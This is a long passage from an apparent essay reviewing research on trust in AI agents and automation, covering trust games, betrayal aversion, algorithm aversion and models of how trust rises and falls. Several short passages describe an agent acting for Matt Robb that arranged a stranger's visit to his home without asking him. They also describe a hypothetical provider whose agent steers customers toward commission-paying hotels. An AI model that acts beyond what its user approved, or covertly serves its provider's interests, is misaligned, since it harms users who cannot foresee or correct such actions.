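Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann reviewed research on trust between people and trust in automation in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), to help improve the design of decision aids. They found that people base the two kinds of trust mainly on different things. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* summarizes the review as saying that people judge one another on integrity, ability and benevolence, whereas technology has no intentions of its own, although it may reflect its designers' biases. Madhavan and Wiegmann also concluded that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's because they expect automation to be nearly perfect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024)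 report in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that the evidence for this expectation is now mixed.

A review of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the task, since people usually work with machines and with other people on different things. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) avoided this problem by keeping everything else the same. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to another operator, who was in fact the same automatic controller.

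Participants tended to delegate more when they trusted their partner more, whether they believed it was a machine or a person, but the link was weaker with a supposed person. With a supposed person, they also delegated more if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy, which made no difference with the machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but carry it alone with a machine. If so, a user could think equally well of an agent and a human assistant and still delegate different amounts of work to them.

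In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues came closer to testing ability, benevolence and integrity one at a time. They gave 44 people $50 each to play five rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round the participant lent between $1 and $13 to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money and then sent some of it back. The partner was either a person in another room or a small humanoid robot on the desk. The researchers had recorded both partners' moves beforehand.

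In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways:

- An *ability* failure meant playing badly, for instance by running into buildings.
- A *benevolence* failure meant collecting mostly red boxes, which earned money for the partner alone.
- An *integrity* failure meant playing well but sending back less than promised, for no apparent reason.

Participants got back the same amount in every case, so only the reason for the disappointing return differed. Playing badly lowered ratings of ability more than the other failures did. Ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by about the same amount whatever the partner had done wrong. Overall, the robot's ratings did not differ significantly from the person's, but participants lent more to the robot after the failures.

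Participants may also have judged the robot's integrity differently from the person's. The robot got lower integrity ratings than the person after playing badly but higher ones after breaking its promise, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Perhaps participants didn't think a robot could really cheat them. The experiment had only about seven people for each combination of partner and failure, so the lack of a significant difference in the ratings isn't strong evidence that people judge robots and humans alike. A robot also has no obvious use for money, which makes its selfishness puzzling.

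The stakes may also affect which partner people choose. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to pick the safest route for a military convoy after a human and an automated tool gave them conflicting advice. Trust in the human rose as the perceived risk increased, and trust in the tool fell as the workload increased.

These experiments all used simple machines or scripted partners, so they can't show how people respond to an agent that writes fluent messages and chooses its own tasks. Their results suggest that people can apply much the same standards to a machine as to a person, though those standards may not lead to correct predictions about the machine.

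### Which conclusions carry over to an AI agent

Someone who hires an accountant to sort out a complicated inheritance assumes the accountant can add. Skill at a hard task implies skill at easier ones because hard tasks usually include easier ones and people tend to learn those first. Even between people, this inference works only within a domain.

An AI agent that does one task well can fail at another, even in the same domain. It might write an excellent appeal against a parking fine and then submit it with the wrong license plate. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a language model, and an errand also depends on the websites and tools the agent uses. Knowing when to stop and ask seems easy to most people, but Oh and colleagues found only a weak link between that skill and doing the work correctly.

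Users therefore need to judge an agent separately on each kind of task. People can do this with machines in some settings. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They add that this precision depends on the information operators have. Consumer agents make it harder because they use the same name and friendly voice for every task, regardless of how well they do it.

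Past conduct is a good guide to a person's future conduct because character and skills change slowly. An agent's record, however, belongs to a particular combination of model, software and connected accounts, and the provider can replace the model overnight without changing the agent's name. A passenger who has had 50 smooth rides with a taxi company doesn't know whether the same driver will come tomorrow, but the rides are evidence about how the company chooses its drivers. Similarly, a good record supports trust in the agent itself only until the next substantial change. After that, it supports trust in the provider, and only to the extent that the provider tests new versions properly and tells customers about them.

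A new customer can learn more from strangers' experiences with an agent than from strangers' experiences with human assistants in general. Many customers use the same version of an agent, so a fault that one of them discovers may well affect the rest, whereas one plumber's mistake is little evidence about other plumbers. Agents have this advantage even though copies of the same version differ in their users' notes, permissions and instructions.

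An agent's reputation is valuable information if it's accurate, but it may not be. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

Reputation also works as an incentive. A local electrician who depends on recommendations has a reason to do careful work even for a customer they dislike. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't fear losing one. The provider can lose customers and face lawsuits, so people should place any trust based on fear of sanctions in the provider. But sanctions work only when somebody notices the problem and traces it to its source. Robb's complaint about the pickup drew a public reply from Meta, but a customer whose agent regularly books slightly worse flights than it could have found will probably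 never complain.

People can also trust strangers almost at once. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called this "swift trust" in 1996 and described it in temporary groups such as film crews, whose members must depend on one another before they have had time to get acquainted. Much of this trust is based on roles. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people also trust without any history when they focus on what they could gain.

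A role also implies limits. A new nurse knows without being told not to interfere with a patient's finances. When a provider calls its product an assistant, customers may, as Robb apparently did, expect it to recognise an assistant's limits without being told. But AI agents have no shared profession that teaches or enforces those limits. Each provider sets its own agent's limits and can change them.

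Lee and See warn that even among people, trust based on roles is fragile and can collapse in abnormal situations, when the usual assurances no longer apply. An agent that has made 20 ordinary bookings without overstepping has shown little about what it will do when the approved room is unavailable. Customers would do better to base this kind of trust on limits that the provider has published and built into the software than on the word "assistant".

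In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Russell Hardin argued that one person typically trusts another because the other wants the relationship to continue and so has their own reason to take the first person's interests into account. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest", and it requires no shared role or goodwill. A shopkeeper gives a regular customer the right change partly because the customer might otherwise shop elsewhere.

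When a user cancels a subscription, the provider loses the fee, but the AI agent loses nothing, as far as anyone can tell. Hardin's reasoning therefore applies to the provider rather than to the agent. It gives customers some grounds for trust, even though a company that acts for profit fails the test of benevolence.

Those grounds for trust are limited. A provider wants to keep its customers as a group, but losing any one of them would do it little harm. It also has a reason to protect their interests only where they would notice the harm and leave because of it. Muse's users pay no fee they could withhold, though Meta presumably still wants them to keep using it.

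Using an agent for longer may also weaken the user's position. A long relationship between two people often gives both more to lose. But after a year with an agent, a user may have handed over passwords, preferences and a dozen connected accounts, which would be tedious to set up again elsewhere. The provider then has less reason to worry that the user will leave, at a time when the user has the most at stake.

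## Betrayal by a person and failure by a machine

A traveler can lose a $500 deposit because a storm destroyed the hotel or because a travel agent stole the money. The loss is the same, but most people would mind the theft more, and some would turn down a good deal to avoid the chance of it. Economists call this betrayal aversion, meaning that people are less willing to take a risk when another person's choice, rather than chance, decides the outcome. Some people will refuse useful help from AI agents if they feel this aversion toward them, but if they feel it only toward people, they may trust an AI agent with things they would never trust to a stranger.

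### The price of a possible betrayal

Economists usually measure trust with a trust game, in which two anonymous strangers play for real money. In the best-known version, from 1995, the first player gets $10 and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player would keep everything, so a first player who sends money is relying on a stranger's decency.

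The amount sent is hard to interpret, though. A player who sends nothing may expect to be cheated, may dislike all gambles, or may particularly hate the thought of being cheated. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, found a way to separate these motives, using a version of the game cut down to three outcomes.

| What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
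| The first player takes the sure payment | $10 | $10 |
| The first player takes the risk and the second honors the trust | $15 | $15 |
| The first player takes the risk and the second betrays the trust | $8 | $22 |

They then asked first players for the lowest probability of a trustworthy partner at which they would take the risk. The second players recorded what they would do if a first player took the risk. If the share of trustworthy second players was at least as high as a first player's minimum, that player took the risk with a randomly assigned partner. Otherwise both players got $10. First players gain nothing by misstating their minimum, because it has no effect on how many partners are trustworthy. In theory, their opinion of human nature shouldn't affect their minimum, because they aren't being asked to predict how many partners are trustworthy.

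Someone who cares only about average winnings should take the risk when 15p + 8(1 − p) is at least 10, where p is the probability of the good outcome. That simplifies to 7p ≥ 2, so the lowest probability this person should accept is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Other participants faced the same gamble, but a lottery decided the outcome. A passive second person still received $10, $15 or $22, so any envy or generosity would affect both versions alike. The average minimum was 0.32 when the lottery decided and 0.54 when the partner did. A third group, who gambled with no second person involved, asked for 0.37, not significantly different from 0.32. Only 9 of the 31 second players were trustworthy, so anyone who had demanded even odds received the $10.

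A formula from the follow-up study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) converts this gap into a cost of betrayal. Losing by chance is worth 0, winning is worth 1, the sure payment is worth s and a betrayal is worth −b. If p is the probability of winning, a player is indifferent between trusting and taking the sure payment when p − (1 − p)b = s, which gives a minimum acceptable p of (s + b)/(1 + b). With s = 0.32 and a minimum of 0.54, b is about 0.48, nearly half the $7 difference between winning and losing. The participants behaved roughly as if being betrayed cost them another $3 or so on top of the money. This figure is rough because the calculation treats group averages as one person's preferences and every dollar as equally valuable.

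The gap might instead arise because people dislike handing control to someone else or feel uncomfortable profiting from a stranger's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered both possibilities but preferred betrayal as the explanation, because employers in other experiments paid to punish employees who had accepted a generous wage and then shirked. Someone who only disliked losing control would have no reason to do that.

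All 145 participants were students in the Boston area. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues added 688 students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across all six countries, people demanded a probability 0.15 higher when a person decided. The gap was largest in Oman (0.25) and the United States (0.22), and it was not statistically significant in China (0.09) or Brazil (0.08). The Brazilian result is surprising because surveys consistently find very low trust there. One possible reason is that surveys mainly measure whether people expect to be cheated rather than how much they mind it, a distinction that also matters for machines.

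### Unknown odds as a rival explanation

Unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, the odds that a stranger will be honest are unknown. Economists call such risks ambiguous, and many people dislike them. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues argued that ambiguity could not affect their results, because a player can say they would take the risk at a probability of 0.4 or better without knowing the actual probability.

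In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) replied that this is true only of ideally consistent players, who consider each possible figure separately. Real people choose their minimum before they learn the figure, and probably see the arrangement as one uncertain gamble. Their numerical examples show that attitudes to ambiguity could then produce the gap without any betrayal aversion.

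Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam, who made bets that could win them €15. One group bet on which of three letters was on a hidden card. Another bet on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and a third on which of three ways a partner would divide the money in a trust game. For each bet, they looked for the known probability of winning €15 that the participant found equally attractive. Suppose someone finds a bet that the card shows an A as attractive as a 30% chance of €15, and a bet that it doesn't as attractive as a 60% chance. One of the two bets must win, so the missing 10% reflects a dislike of not knowing the odds.

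Participants disliked unknown odds when a card decided the outcome, but showed no significant dislike when a partner did, even in the trust game. The trust game differed in that participants responded less to differences in likelihood, as if every outcome were closer to fifty-fifty. The objection therefore rests on this weaker response rather than on a simple dislike of ambiguity. People who think this way will be too hopeful about a stranger who is probably dishonest and too wary of one who is probably honest, so they would look averse to betrayal only when the odds were good.

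This experiment may have missed some of what makes betrayal unpleasant. Participants bet on what their partner would do, and some bets paid out if the partner was selfish. Someone who won €15 because their partner was selfish had little reason to feel betrayed. Still, Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found no betrayal aversion, so the effect seems to depend on how researchers test for it.

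### Putting a machine in the partner's place

Replacing a human partner with a machine lets researchers remove the betrayer while keeping the odds of betrayal the same. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made each choice as often as humans did. Participants trusted the human less, even though the switch did not change their attitudes to ambiguity or their beliefs about how others would behave. Ambiguity also had an effect, which suggests that both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. Software that reads facial expressions detected more anger toward human partners while participants were still deciding, before any betrayal. Such software can make mistakes, but the result is consistent with people anticipating betrayal.

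In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) ran a similar comparison with 387 people, mostly undergraduates, and found no difference in trust. They used the $10 game in which the experimenter triples the money. The partner was a person, a computer program that the researchers called a robot, or a robot whose winnings went to a person who made no decisions. Participants knew that the robots picked their responses at random from those that people had given to the same offer. On average, participants sent $6.01 to the person, $6.11 to the robot playing alone and $6.18 to the robot playing for someone else.

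The robot playing for someone else is much like Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery, since a person gains from the outcome but doesn't choose it. Betrayal aversion should therefore have made participants send noticeably less to the human partner. Participants may have differed in ways the average doesn't show, though. With a human partner, 13% sent nothing, compared with 7% and 5% in the two robot versions, but more also sent the full $10 (32%, compared with 24% and 19%). These differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, a human partner discourages some people from sending money and encourages others to send more.

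In this experiment, participants risked the same amount of money with a robot as with a person but took the result less personally. Poor returns frustrated them to a similar extent with either partner, but when a person had decided how much to return, their anger rose more steeply with losses and their gratitude rose more steeply with gains.

### Advisers that might cheat

Handing a decision to an adviser is closer to what users do with AI agents. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes a 40-round investment game with 275 people, who joined by video call. In each round, participants could choose how much to put into a risky asset or leave the choice to an adviser. Some had a human adviser, a business student who appeared on the call in professional dress, and others had an algorithm. Both advisers used the same formula, which earned more than people did by themselves.

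After ten rounds, some participants read a warning that the adviser would occasionally over-invest deliberately to suit its own interests. Others read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest got no warning. The warning about deliberate over-investing reduced use of the human adviser by about 16%, while the warning about errors made no difference. When the adviser was an algorithm, even the warning about deliberate over-investing had no significant effect.

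Participants who had read that the student might put himself first used his advice less, which cost them about $2, a loss of almost 20%, although the statistical evidence for this loss was fairly weak. Kormylo then repeated the experiment with university students and a different human adviser. This time the loss was clearer, at $2.13, but the evidence that people used the adviser less was weaker. *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), the article that Kormylo and co-authors later published, also reports betrayal aversion toward the human adviser and none toward the algorithm.

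The two groups may not have understood the warning in the same way. In every round, the algorithm's users saw a short reminder that it would "occasionally over-invest even when it is not clear" that the market was good. They could easily have read this as describing a badly chosen setting, whereas the same words about a person suggest someone gambling with other people's money. Perhaps participants would have forgiven a disloyal algorithm, or perhaps they never thought an algorithm could be disloyal.

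### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

A much larger study found the opposite, that people trusted a machine less than a person. Fabian Dvorak and three other economists recruited more than 3,000 people to play five two-player games, including a trust game. In each pair, ChatGPT could make the decisions for one player, but both players still collected their own winnings. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people were less trusting and cooperative in all five games when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. Both players earned less as a result.

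The participants expected ChatGPT to be selfish and unfair, but it usually chose what was best for both players together. In most of the games, they therefore lost money by protecting themselves against betrayal. The exception was a game in which both players had to pick the same item from a list, such as the same planet. ChatGPT was a poor partner in that game because it rarely picked the popular answer.

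People who weren't sure whether ChatGPT was involved treated their partner just as they would a person. When participants could let ChatGPT decide on their behalf, they did so about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player wouldn't find out. Petrova points out that this isn't necessarily a sign of trust, because delegating also saves effort and spares people some guilt about a selfish choice. But it suggests that people judge an AI system differently depending on whose side it is on. In Matt Robb's case, the agent was acting for him and not for the buyer who went to his house.

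People may also treat someone else's agent worse than they would treat its owner. *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) reversed the usual roles by making 539 people the ones being trusted. Each participant learned that a partner had passed up a guaranteed 30 credits apiece to let the participant choose. The participant could split the gains evenly, at 70 credits each, or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. When the partner was a person, 58% split the gains evenly, compared with 42% when it was a bot.

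This result concerns people's obligations to machines, not their trust in them, though both may have the same source, since someone who thinks a bot can't be wronged may also think it can't wrong anyone. Participants may also have taken the money because they thought nobody would miss it, as they had no information about whether the bot was paid. Their general attitude to AI made no difference to how often they honored the trust.

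### Fairness, profit and choice

Depending on the study, participants trusted a machine more than a person, equally, or less. Much of this difference probably comes from what they expected the machine to do. Schniter and colleagues told participants that the robot copied people, and Delle Foglie and colleagues checked that expectations were the same for both kinds of partner. In the ChatGPT study, participants had to guess what the machine would do, and they guessed wrong. Their caution therefore looks more like the low trust in the Brazilian surveys than like betrayal aversion. They may have thought a bad outcome likely, but not minded it any more than if a person had caused it.

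A new user of an agent is in a similar position to those participants, because nobody has told them how often it behaves as a decent person would. If pessimism is the main obstacle to trust, accurate information about the agent's conduct should help a lot. It would help less with real betrayal aversion, since someone who hates being cheated may refuse to trust even when the odds are in their favor.

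A second possible explanation is that people care who profits. Schniter and colleagues tested this by having the robot play either for nobody or for a person. The amount that participants sent hardly changed. When a person stood to gain, participants who sent little felt guiltier, whether that person or a robot was deciding. When the robot played for nobody, sending little was not linked to guilt. So having a beneficiary doesn't seem to be enough to make people distrust a machine, at least when they know that it behaves like a person.

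With a consumer agent, it is harder to see who benefits. Suppose a provider earns commission from certain hotels, and its agent steers customers toward them. Customers would probably be suspicious if a human travel agent did this. If they react as Kormylo's participants did, they may treat the AI agent's odd recommendations as a glitch, although the provider is making money from them. A lack of betrayal aversion is an advantage when people use an algorithm that has no stake in the result, but it could leave them exposed when the algorithm's owner has one.

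People may also respond to whether the machine seems to choose. A lottery doesn't, and neither does a robot that draws its answer at random from a list of human ones. Kormylo found that with a human adviser, only the prospect of deliberate over-investing put people off, which shows how much choice can matter. ChatGPT comes closer to choosing, because it works out an answer to the situation at hand and can give reasons for it. If seeming to choose triggers betrayal aversion, people should feel it more toward an agent built on a language model than toward the simpler machines in these games.

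The ChatGPT study can't confirm this, because its participants also expected selfishness, and either reaction would have made them hold back. Researchers could separate the two with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's question, by asking people for the lowest probability of a fair outcome they would accept from a language model, a person and a lottery, with the same payoffs each time. An answer near 0.32 for the language model would mean that people were treating it like dice, while one near 0.54 would mean that they thought it could betray them.

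### Machines that seem human

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one of Nass's experiments, people who had used a computer tutor rated it more kindly when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such behavior mindless, because people who know that a computer has no feelings do it anyway.

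If people always applied their social habits to machines, betrayal aversion should extend to machines too. Kormylo predicted that it would, though more weakly than with people, but found no evidence of it. Perhaps people apply these habits mainly when they have little to lose. Being polite to a computer tutor carries no risk, but Kormylo's participants had money at stake in every round, which gave them a reason to think about what they were dealing with.

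However, some evidence suggests that people can feel betrayed by objects that don't resemble a person. Kormylo describes a 2003 study in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. With one, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second airbag is about twice as safe, but only about a third of people chose it.

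An airbag has the job of protecting the driver, even though it has no face or voice. Koehler and Gershoff found that this kind of duty also affects how people judge one another. For example, people think treason is worse when a soldier commits it than when someone in an unrelated job does. So an agent's role could matter as much as its manner. A user might be more upset if an agent meant to guard their bank account gives away the password than if a chattier agent picks a bad restaurant. The airbag question was hypothetical, though, and some people may simply have found it horrible to imagine being killed by a safety device.

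Ewart de Visser and colleagues tested human likeness more directly in *Almost Human* (2016). In three experiments, people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an animated character or a human. Their trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially if they were more uncertain.

This fits an argument that making a machine seem more like an agent increases both trust in it and the pain of being let down by it. If people think a machine can mean well, they will more readily excuse its mistakes, but they may also see some of its failures as choices, because they think it could have meant well and decided not to. De Visser's experiments support the claim about trust. They don't test the claim about pain, because the failures in them were bad advice, which is a failure of ability, and not selfish acts. The anger in Schniter and colleagues' game supports the claim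 about pain, but only by comparing a person with a plain program, and the two differ in many ways besides how much they seem like agents.

The ChatGPT results are hard to reconcile with the argument. ChatGPT converses far more like a person than a lottery or a pricing formula does, but people trusted it less than they trusted a person, even though it hadn't let anyone down. Adapting it to the personality of the player it represented didn't help. Human-like conversation may persuade people that a machine can have motives without persuading them that its motives are good. If so, a friendly manner could make an agent seem more capable of betrayal before it has earned much trust. This would especially be a problem for an agent that acts for someone else, because the people it deals with have no reason to assume that it means them well.

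### A partner that waits its turn

In all these experiments, the machine acts only when the rules give it a turn. When people have to decide whether to trust it, they choose how much to risk before it can do anything. The machine then picks from a short list of moves, and the person usually knows the worst that can happen. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the worst outcome is ending up with $8 instead of $10.

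A proactive agent, by contrast, may commit its user to something before the user knows there is a decision to make. Robb was never offered a choice between a sure payment and a small chance of having a stranger at the door. Nobody told him the odds, and he stood to lose more than money.

In the games, people who fear betrayal can refuse to take part. Users of a proactive agent have that option mostly when they set it up and decide what to allow. At that point, they can't list the actions they are agreeing to, let alone name a minimum probability for each. The investors in Kormylo's study came closer to using a real agent because they delegated a series of decisions. But they could take back control in any round, and the adviser never invested without being asked.

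A more realistic trust game would let the second player take money from the first player's $10 without waiting for the first player to send it. The second player might invest the money well and return twice as much. Some first players would be delighted, but others would probably want to know who had given the second player permission to take it.

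## How trust rises and falls with experience

Someone who uses an agent for a year decides hundreds of times whether to trust it, and each decision can draw on what happened before. A trust game between strangers who meet once can't show how people use that history.

### Where trust starts

In the usual view, trust between people begins modestly and grows. In a well-known model from 1996, Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker described partners who cooperate at first because they would lose by cheating. Later they cooperate because each can predict what the other will do and, in a few close relationships, because they have come to want the same things.

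The swift trust within film crews is an exception. In *Why do users trust algorithms?*, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022) distinguish initial trust from trust over time. They describe initial trust in technology as fragile because it rests on a first experience or on what other people say. Trust can be high and still be fragile. A parent may completely trust a babysitter someone recommended, then lose all of that trust within two hours.

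Whether trust in AI starts high or low seems to depend on the AI's form. In *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley reviewed about twenty years of research and found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual agents such as chatbots, and in AI built invisibly into other software, tends to start high and fall. Dots and Muse have no body, so if this pattern holds, their users' trust should start high and fall somewhat.

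The proposed reason is that people expect software to be nearly perfect. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students considered an automated decision aid trustworthy before they had seen much of its work. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they knew why the aid might err. If people expect perfection, any error is surprising and easy to remember. They probably don't expect it from a robot that fumbles with a cup, so its competent work comes as a pleasant surprise.

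Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that all of Glikson and Woolley's evidence measures trust. Some of the studies measured people's feelings about an AI system, their attraction to it, or their opinion of AI in general. Part of the decline may therefore be novelty wearing off. For example, someone can enjoy a chatbot less after a week but be just as willing to give it a credit card number.

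### After people see a mistake

Most drivers forgive themselves for taking a detour that turns out to be slower, but many would hesitate to trust a satnav that made the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a similar example to introduce five experiments on what people do after seeing an algorithm err.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each of a set of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how successful the student had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to base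 their bonus on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38. But people who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three further experiments. In two of them, people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another, people chose between the model and an earlier participant, so they weren't only defending their own judgment. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

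Some of this loss of confidence is ordinary learning. Participants who had not seen the model's predictions had more confidence in it than in people, but its predictions in the first experiment were off by an average of 23 percentiles, so some loss of confidence was to be expected. The human predictions were off by about 27 percentiles, yet seeing them significantly reduced confidence in the human forecaster in only one of the four experiments that compared the groups. Perhaps participants already expected people to make poor predictions.

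Lower confidence doesn't explain everything, because most participants who were equally confident in both still bet on the human. In 2020, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggested that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect answer and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad answer and a worse one. Someone with those preferences may choose an erratic forecaster that could be exactly right over a steady one that will usually be a little off.

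### How far the finding extends

This work concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, but researchers often cite it as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. In Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, use the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly to include a "softer" form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. A customer who refuses to try an agent shows at most this softer form.

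The narrower claim, that a mistake reduces trust in an algorithm more than trust in a person, has some independent support. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced people's use of an automated adviser more than their use of a human one. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, also describe people as losing more trust in algorithms that err than in humans who err.

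Other experiments have not found this difference. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people manage flood protection on a river for ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast the water level, saw advice from an "algorithm" or an "expert", and could then revise their forecast. Both groups got the same advice. It was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, and good in the later rounds.

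The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| ÷ |advice − first forecast|

Someone who first estimates 100 cm, reads advice of 200 cm and settles on 140 cm has given the advice a weight of 0.4. After the bad round, participants did not turn away from the algorithm any more than from the expert. Over the later rounds, their use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. One reason may be that every forecast came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see that the bad round was unusual. A user whose agent has just booked the wrong weekend has no such figure.

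The effect of a mistake on trust also depends on how obvious it is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments comparing mistakes that even a novice can recognize with equally wrong ones that are harder to spot. Blatant mistakes made people more likely to avoid both a forecasting model and a large language model doing a reasoning task. In those two experiments, people avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes also contributed to the aversion to algorithms found in that study.

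This result looks especially relevant to AI agents, which can do difficult work well and then get something easy wrong. Users who judge an agent by a misspelled name will trust it too little with harder work that it does well. They may also trust it too much where its mistakes are hard to notice, such as when it renews insurance at a slightly inflated price.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Reich and colleagues call this assumption "often faulty". Whether an AI agent learns from a mistake depends on the product. A correction typed into one conversation helps in later ones only if the agent saves it, finds it again and applies it.

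If unfamiliarity were the main problem, trust should become harder to damage as agents become more common. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested a similar idea in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. In one of their two studies, 594 people read about a college whose admissions officer or algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who never graduated, then rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6.

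| Usual method in the story | Average rating when the algorithm erred | Average rating when the officer erred |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 |

When the story made algorithms the usual method, the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because people judged the officer more harshly. They were hardly any kinder to the algorithm. Familiarity may therefore do more to lower people's opinion of human assistants than to make people more patient with software. This is weak evidence, because the story was fictional and nobody lost anything by the errors.

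Recent reviews suggest that any general dislike of AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were, on average, 0.21 standard deviations less favorable than responses to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favorable than one responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. They also found that the resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for a personal touch. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge answers to economic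 questions from human economists or AI chatbots and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

These three results mainly concern the attitudes people start with, so they do not contradict the finding that people react badly to seeing an error. The evidence on errors is mixed. An obvious mistake seems to reduce trust in an algorithm, but we can be much less sure that it always does so more than the same mistake by a person.

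### A running score

Researchers who study robots have tried to describe these rises and falls mathematically. In one simple model, a user keeps two running totals. Good outcomes add to a, bad outcomes add to b, and

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

This is the average of a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a success rate. If every outcome added 1, the user would be estimating how often the agent succeeds. The model gives failures a larger weight to reflect the finding that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. Suppose a and b both start at 1, a success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b.

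| What has happened | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 27 further successes | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |

One failure can cancel many successes, and the more a user trusted the agent before the failure, the more successes it takes to regain that trust. For trust to stay at a level t, a must remain t/(1 − t) times as large as b. A failure adds 3 to b, so regaining the old level takes 3t/(1 − t) successes, which is 3 for a user whose trust was 0.50, 27 at 0.90 and 297 at 0.99.

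X. Jessie Yang and co-authors identified three regularities in how people adjust their trust in automation, and the running score reproduces each of them:

- *Continuity* means that trust now depends on trust a moment ago. The totals carry over from one errand to the next.
- *Negativity bias* means that a failure moves trust more than a success does. The weight of 3 produces this.
- *Stabilization* means that trust settles down as experience accumulates. With totals of 90 and 10, a failure lowers trust only from 0.90 to 0.87.

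Stabilization makes the fall smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. The user with totals of 90 and 10 also needs 27 successes to get back to exactly 0.90.

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (2021), Guo and Yang fitted a model of this kind to 39 people who worked with four drones on a simulated surveillance mission. They estimated separate weights for each person, and the typical prediction error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people didn't follow the usual pattern. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers".

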